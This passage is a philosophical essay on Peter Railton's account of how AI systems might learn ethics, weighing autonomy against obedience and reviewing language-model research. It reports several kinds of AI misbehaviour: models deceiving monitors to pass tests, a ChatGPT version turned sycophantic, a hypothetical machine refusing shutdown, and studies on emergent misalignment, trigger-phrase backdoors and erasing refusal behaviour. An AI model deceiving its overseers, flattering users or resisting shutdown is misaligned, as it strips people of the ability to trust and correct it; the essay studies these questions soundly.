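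Railton doesn't say what the system should decide, and the answer depends on details he leaves open. If the reading suggests a heart attack and she is confused, most people would want the system to call the doctor. If she understands the danger and has decided against further treatment, a good nurse would usually respect her decision. Her right to decide is itself ethically relevant, so the system has to weigh it along with her wishes and her health. It could also explain the risk and ask her to call the doctor herself. If it simply overrules her, she may switch it off, leaving her vital signs unmonitored.

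Lucas Perry, who interviewed Railton, pointed out that a machine free to disagree with us may be wrong. If it had learned ethics better than we have, we could learn from its disagreement, but if it had learned badly, the result could be a catastrophe. When Perry asked how he balanced these risks, Railton said, "Wish I had an answer." He then described the risk of a system with no moral autonomy, which is that it will serve people with malicious aims just as it serves anyone else. He can't think of a good defence against such people except to have trustworthy systems as allies. These systems would have to act too fast for humans to follow, so they would need a "moral core", a responsiveness to ethically relevant features that lasts however capable they become.

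This shows that obedience is dangerous, but not that autonomy is less dangerous. Railton's standard is that an autonomous system should be at least as likely as we are to get things right. Suppose a nurse and a care system each make the right decision 95 percent of the time. A thousand nurses will make different mistakes, and their colleagues will catch some of them, but a thousand copies of the system may all make the same mistake about the same kind of patient.

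The argument about malicious users also supports a freedom to refuse better than a freedom to intervene. Children who won't jab a classmate with a pencil are only refusing an order, and a system that refuses to help with a fraud likewise does its part without drastic action. A system that calls a doctor against a patient's wishes is intervening. In the chapter, Railton mostly describes the cautious kind of autonomy, in which a machine declines a command, suspends a goal when evidence of harm builds up, or asks for advice. A machine limited to this would be less useful in an emergency, but people could more easily undo its mistakes. Even refusal needs limits, because a machine that had learned badly might refuse an order to shut down.

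### Who chooses what it learns from?

Symons argues that choosing which experiences a machine will have is already a moral decision. A developer has to decide, for example, whether to let it learn about sex from pornography or about race from extremist forums. He says that anyone who wanted an AI as vulgar and racist as many humans could simply train it on internet text. Placing the machine among people instead doesn't avoid the problem, since some social environments are better than others at producing decent adults. He concludes that a moral learner needs morally sensitive teachers who are critical of the norms of their own community.

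Railton accepts part of this. He told the Future of Life Institute that a learning system with bad data will have a problem, and that learning isn't "a magic solution". When he was growing up, he said, heterosexuals could believe all kinds of things about gay people because they had so little knowing contact with them. Then many gay people came out, and others discovered that they already had gay friends and colleagues whom they admired. His remedy for bad data is broader and less biased experience. That would help a machine with false beliefs about a group, but the machine would also observe many people being cruel. To choose whom to learn from, it would need something like Symons's teachers, or standards of its own.

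Symons also says Railton recommends conformity to a community, which is nearly the opposite of what Railton writes in the chapter. Railton wants machines to keep some autonomy in what they evaluate and do, as children do.

But Symons's description fits one of the training methods. In the adversarial game, the machine wins when the judge can't tell its work from a person's. Railton suggested in the interview that the game could use moral judgments. A machine that rejected a common prejudice would then be easier for the judge to identify. In 1970, for example, it would have done better by calling homosexuality a disorder. The game could bring a machine up to ordinary human competence, which is the goal Railton sets in the chapter, but it would penalise the machine for going any further.

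### One bundle of skills

In the week of Railton's third Oxford lecture, the AI company DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could hold a dialogue, label images, play games and control movement. Railton admitted that it was still mediocre at some of these tasks, but he was interested that one model could do them all, because he thinks that human linguistic, social and moral skills also form a bundle. To understand what someone means, a listener may have to recognise deception or coercion and give an unclear remark a charitable reading. A program that was good only at language would therefore never be fully competent at it.

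He makes the same case about driving. Suppose you want to merge onto a highway and a gap opens in front of an approaching car. Its driver may have slowed down to let you in, or may be about to speed up and close the gap. To merge safely, you have to work out which, and so would a self-driving car. Railton reports that in simulations, cars that infer other drivers' goals from their movements merge better than cars that calculate only speeds and positions. Chess programs can beat any human without making such inferences, but chess has a fixed board and a limited number of moves.

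Railton calls such a car an agent in a modest sense. An agent has a model of its surroundings and a reward function, which scores outcomes. It chooses actions by their expected results, compares those results with what happens, and updates its model. It doesn't need consciousness, emotions or a sense of self. Railton calls such systems possible allies, more than tools but without the standing of persons.

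Allies need terms for cooperating, and Railton takes these from Hobbes. The two fishing boats faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Under Hobbes's "laws of nature," people should seek peace first, repay kindness and pardon those who repent. On Railton's reading, a reasonable agent starts by cooperating without a guarantee, and because this is risky, the other side can take it as sincere. People often behave this way. When researchers gave people in small-scale societies real money to divide with a stranger, no society followed the selfish strategy of keeping it all.

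Artificial agents would need similar motives, and by the third lecture Railton had a long list. It includes helping strangers, contributing to shared efforts without expecting a direct return, finding cooperation rewarding, caring whether others reach their goals, and punishing unfairness even when the punisher ends up worse off. He wants designers to put as many of these motives as they can into a machine's reward function, because the overlap makes the system safer if one fails. Regulators could then inspect and license machines, as they do with vehicles and drugs.

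This is a considerable change from the talk, in which Railton asked whether to build morality into machines or let them learn it. The machine still learns what people are like and what harms them, but its designers now build in much of its reason to care. Railton describes what they build in as general-purpose social motives, but caring whether others reach their goals is a large part of what most people mean by ethics. The change also makes his position easier to defend against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If designers supply the concern for others, intelligence doesn't have to produce it, and the thesis becomes a good reason to supply it.

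Railton expects a community of humans and such machines to make better decisions than a single superintelligence. He relies on the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent. But the theorem assumes that the voters' errors are independent. Railton uses this assumption to argue against a superintelligence that splits itself into many agents, since they would all share its blind spots. A community whose artificial members were mostly copies of a few commercial products would have the same problem.

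### Can a machine be party to a contract?

Agents that cooperate well with each other may not cooperate with humans. Railton imagines Teslas that trade information and mislead other drivers so that Tesla owners get the parking spaces. He expects the public to respond by regulating the cars. A social contract is supposed to prevent this by giving all its parties terms they can accept, but philosophers who heard the lectures doubted that a machine could be a party to one.

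In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Maximilian Kiener reports an objection from the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan and others in the audience. They argued that satisfying an interest, in the sense that matters to philosophers, increases well-being, and that AI systems have no well-being, so their "interests" are not like ours. Railton conceded the difference but insisted that the systems have genuine interests, because events can advance or set back the objectives defined by their reward functions.

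In the third lecture, Railton defends this notion with the example of a college that owns oil stocks. Everyone on its board might personally want to sell them, yet the board might still decide that selling was against the college's interest. A court could rule on whether the board was right. The college isn't conscious, and its interest isn't that of any board member.

The example shows that we can talk sensibly about interests without consciousness, which may be enough for predicting how an agent will bargain. But it doesn't show that such interests matter in themselves. People care about a college's interests largely because of what it does for students, scholars and the public. If it no longer did anything for anyone, few would think that closing it wronged the college. Railton's theory of value seems to support McMahan. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that value comes into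 the world with creatures for whom something matters, which he explained in terms of a "subjectivity" for which things can go better or worse. A machine with a reward function and no experience doesn't obviously have such a subjectivity.

In the University of Oxford interview, Railton tries to close the gap. He thinks that if an artificial agent earned money by trading and lent you some, it would be unfair to the agent not to pay it back, whether or not it has any feelings. He also thinks we should be honest with self-driving cars, because if drivers fake signals to squeeze in, the cars will learn to block them and everyone will get home later. The car example is convincing, but people's interest in getting home is enough to explain it. The loan is a better test because the only victim is the machine, but Railton offers little more than his sense that failing to repay it would be unfair.

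Kiener adds three doubts. The word "benefit" may be only a metaphor when we apply it to a machine. Trust also differs from reliance, because a friend who fails to help you move house betrays you, while a computer that breaks down only frustrates you. Finally, the parties to a contract hold each other to account, and Railton agrees that AI systems can't yet do this in any morally relevant sense.

The point about trust weakens Railton's case only a little, because his default trust is a kind of reliance and doesn't require any chance of betrayal. Accountability is a more serious problem, because a contract does little good if nothing happens to a party that breaks it. Railton suggests reputation scores like those of ride services, so that a car with a bad record would lose passengers. This would deter only a car whose reward function valued future passengers. In the chapter, Railton compares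 artificial agents to corporations and governments, which also lack a unified consciousness and which we have partly learned to restrain. But a court can fine a corporation or send its directors to prison, whereas when a self-driving car breaks its side of the bargain, the court will still have to turn to the people who built it or own it.

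## Have AI systems since learned ethics as he expected?

Railton gave his Oxford lectures about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbots like ChatGPT run on large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. These models can discuss moral questions although nobody programmed an ethical theory into them. That seems similar to what Railton predicted, though his own claims about it are more modest.

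### What Railton says about language models

In *Moral Psychology and Ethical Theory* (Railton 2024), a talk for the fiftieth anniversary of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, he treated language models as support for his account of learning because they had acquired some marks of general intelligence "without calling upon in-built modules or principles". But he accepted that they make things up and have only a shallow grasp of the world. He thought most language models lacked the contact with physical and social reality that people get by making guesses, acting on them and finding out when they are wrong.

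Railton's evidence that machines could learn norms came from simulations in which artificial agents interact repeatedly. In these simulations, agents formed information-sharing communities that opportunists could not take over, and managed a common resource without exhausting it.

Railton's fullest statement on current AI is *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper with Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at Michigan. They say that developers train current models from scratch with "uniform priors", so that no expectation starts out stronger than any other. Humans, by contrast, descend from a long line of ancestors whom natural selection favored for being sociable. Chai and Railton conclude that the "upbringing" of AI agents deserves as much attention as children's, and that agents won't learn ethics "without relevant, engaged experience".

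Railton has made a real concession since 2020, when he suggested that a learner might need little more than curiosity and default trust to start. He and Chai now call the creation of many capable agents without our inherited sociability "a problem of unknown dimensions". They still count moral abilities among general problem-solving skills, but the missing inheritance would be much less worrying if those abilities reliably came with intelligence.

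Railton returned to the subject in a lecture at the University of Delaware in March 2026, ten years after the New York talk. In the abstract of *Living with Artificial Agents* (Railton 2026), he still asks whether research on children might show how artificial agents "could acquire sensitivity to concerns of safety and ethics".

### How developers train a language model

A developer first has the model predict the next word in a huge body of text, and adjusts it slightly after each error. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Some developers also use written principles. In the original version of Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and the developer then trains it on the improved versions.

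The first stage fits Railton's proposal well. He wanted machines to watch people and predict what they would do next, and a novel or a court transcript is hard to predict without some idea of what people want and which of them is lying. This is why Symons could say that language models arguably follow Railton's advice already, while adding that Railton probably had something richer than text in mind.

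But prediction alone doesn't seem to have been enough. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral philosopher who tests these models recalls that early systems were so bad at ethics that even minimal competence seemed hopeless. This changed once developers began training models to follow instructions. Chai and Railton likewise call human feedback a "vital link" between a model of language and one that can adapt to the person it is talking to.

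This kind of feedback is still a poor substitute for a social life. A child who grabs toys may find that the same children won't play with her the next day. A language model is trained on accounts of millions of quarrels without taking part in any. The people who rate its answers usually move on to the next answer, and their goodwill affects the model only through the rating. Training therefore rewards the model for pleasing them, but it has no lasting relationship with them to maintain. Friends also like flattery, but they usually notice eventually when it has done them no good. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic.

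### Right verdicts and right reasons

The studies below bear on three of Railton's claims, though none was designed to test his theory. The first claim is that a machine can learn to tell right from wrong without a rulebook.

The Allen Institute for AI tried something close to this in 2021 with Delphi, a language model that gives a moral verdict on any situation a user types in. Its makers trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, and published the journal version as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues 2025). According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi rates ignoring a phone call from your boss as bad, and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable if you are in a meeting. It would be hard to write a list of rules that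 anticipated many such details.

Delphi also made strange mistakes. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Its makers found that it had trouble judging lawbreaking, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry.

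Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole enterprise in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that a system that predicts what people would say ends up prescribing what people should do, though nobody has given it the authority. Railton could agree with much of this. Delphi learned from labelled verdicts, the method he hoped to improve on, and it did not interact with the people it judged. Its successes show that a system can learn many ordinary moral distinctions from examples. He would expect roughly the failures it had, because it had nothing but examples to learn from.

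Agreement with people's verdicts is a weak test because a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mostly checked whether models matched human judgments on carefully prepared cases. Seth Lazar, in MINT Lab's *Conference Presentation*, says that competence means being able to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and decide which matter most. This is close to Railton's apt responsiveness, which also includes acting on the result.

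Kilov, Lazar and three colleagues built such a test in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual short cases, which mention little except what matters morally, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. Real situations are more like these harder cases. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed, but the experiment shows that a prepared case makes moral judgment easier by picking out the relevant facts in advance.

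Models can give reasons that people find convincing. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had Americans rate moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. So Railton's first claim looks right for judging and explaining. But advice is weak evidence of how the adviser behaves, whether that is a columnist or a model.

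### Can developers remove the ethics and keep the intelligence?

Railton's second claim, the root connection, implies that ethical responsiveness is hard to remove from a mind without damaging its general intelligence, and researchers have come close to trying this.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that has security holes, without telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics in general. Yet on a set of unrelated questions, the new model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no malicious answers. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for the same kind of insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

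The comparison with the security class supports Railton most. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the betrayal of the user apparently changed the model's general behavior. A model that responds to this difference has learned something about intent and harm, and has connected it with how it acts in other situations.

But Railton needs a connection between ethics and intelligence, and the experiment shows only that one kind of bad conduct is connected with others. The model didn't have to lose its intelligence to become malicious, since the researchers counted only coherent answers, and giving harmful advice on many subjects requires knowing what would be harmful. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, so the same network could evidently support both decent and malicious conduct.

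Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 openly available chat models, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of harmful requests. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing, and their other abilities hardly suffered.

Railton has a good reply, because he never claimed that ethics added to a finished mind would be hard to remove. Companies make chatbots in more or less this way, teaching a model to refuse only after it has learned nearly everything else. These results may therefore show what happens without a root connection, but not what would happen if a machine learned ethics and everything else together. But if the root connection holds only for machines trained in the right way, the intelligence of today's models gives us no reason to expect them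 to be ethical.

### Knowing better

Railton's third claim is that learned evaluations guide action, and that learning with others improves them. As a reason for doubt, Chai and Railton mention that some language models have misled people who were trying to monitor them, which helped the models appear to pass tests. Such a model might well call deception wrong if asked, even though it deceives people.

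People also do things they know to be wrong, so a gap between the model's words and its conduct would show that its judgment had too little influence on what it did, not that the judgment was fake. Apt responsiveness requires noticing harm, judging it correctly, and giving it enough weight against one's other aims. A developer can't check the third part by asking the model what it thinks.

Interacting with other agents may not help AI systems learn ethics either. Chai and Railton warn that a group of agents can have effects that don't show up when researchers test each agent alone. For instance, an agent that sees a teammate get credit for cheating might start to cheat too.

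One experiment with groups, which happens to use Railton's own example of fishing, had mixed results. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents share a simulated lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock fully recovers every time. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake the next month. Across this and two similar scenarios, most models ruined the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. They did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

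This question is very old in moral philosophy, and the agents could use it as soon as someone gave it to them. They had learned enough to apply the principle, but they didn't reliably come up with it on their own. That gives designers a reason to combine learning with some explicit teaching.

### Principles with reasons attached

The leading developers now combine them. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with a document that explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also gives reasons for many of its rules.

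Both companies combined built-in ethics with learned ethics. People write down the principles, as in Wolfram's proposed AI constitution, but they use ordinary language and rely on what the model has learned to work out what "harm" or "care" means in a given case. In doing so, the companies concede Railton's main point against rulebooks. He has also moved towards their position, since Chai and Railton accept that designers may impose principles as "guardrails", as long as nobody expects a machine to apply them without practice.

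They differ more over whose judgment should prevail. When aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants Claude to put safety first and ethics second, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model can still refuse in the way Railton admires in small children, because it can decline to help without resisting correction. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source: the company's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Within the company's limits, this is closer to the alignment with users' wishes that Railton has criticized since 2020.

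Chai and Railton welcome Anthropic's earlier work on constitutional AI but call the approach limited, because humans write the constitution entirely for themselves. They doubt that highly capable agents will keep cooperating with us if we give them no standing, and they want such agents to take a growing part in decisions that affect them. This is a fair point about agents that have learned ethics well, but an agent that has learned badly would use its influence badly and might make the same argument to gain more.

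To tell the two apart, a developer has to know whether the reasons in the document have become the model's reasons for acting. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, asks why we should think that Claude's moral explanation of its conduct describes what actually produced it. Parents face a similar problem with a child who has learned to say that hitting hurts. They find out whether she means it by seeing what she does when she wants the toy and thinks no one is watching.
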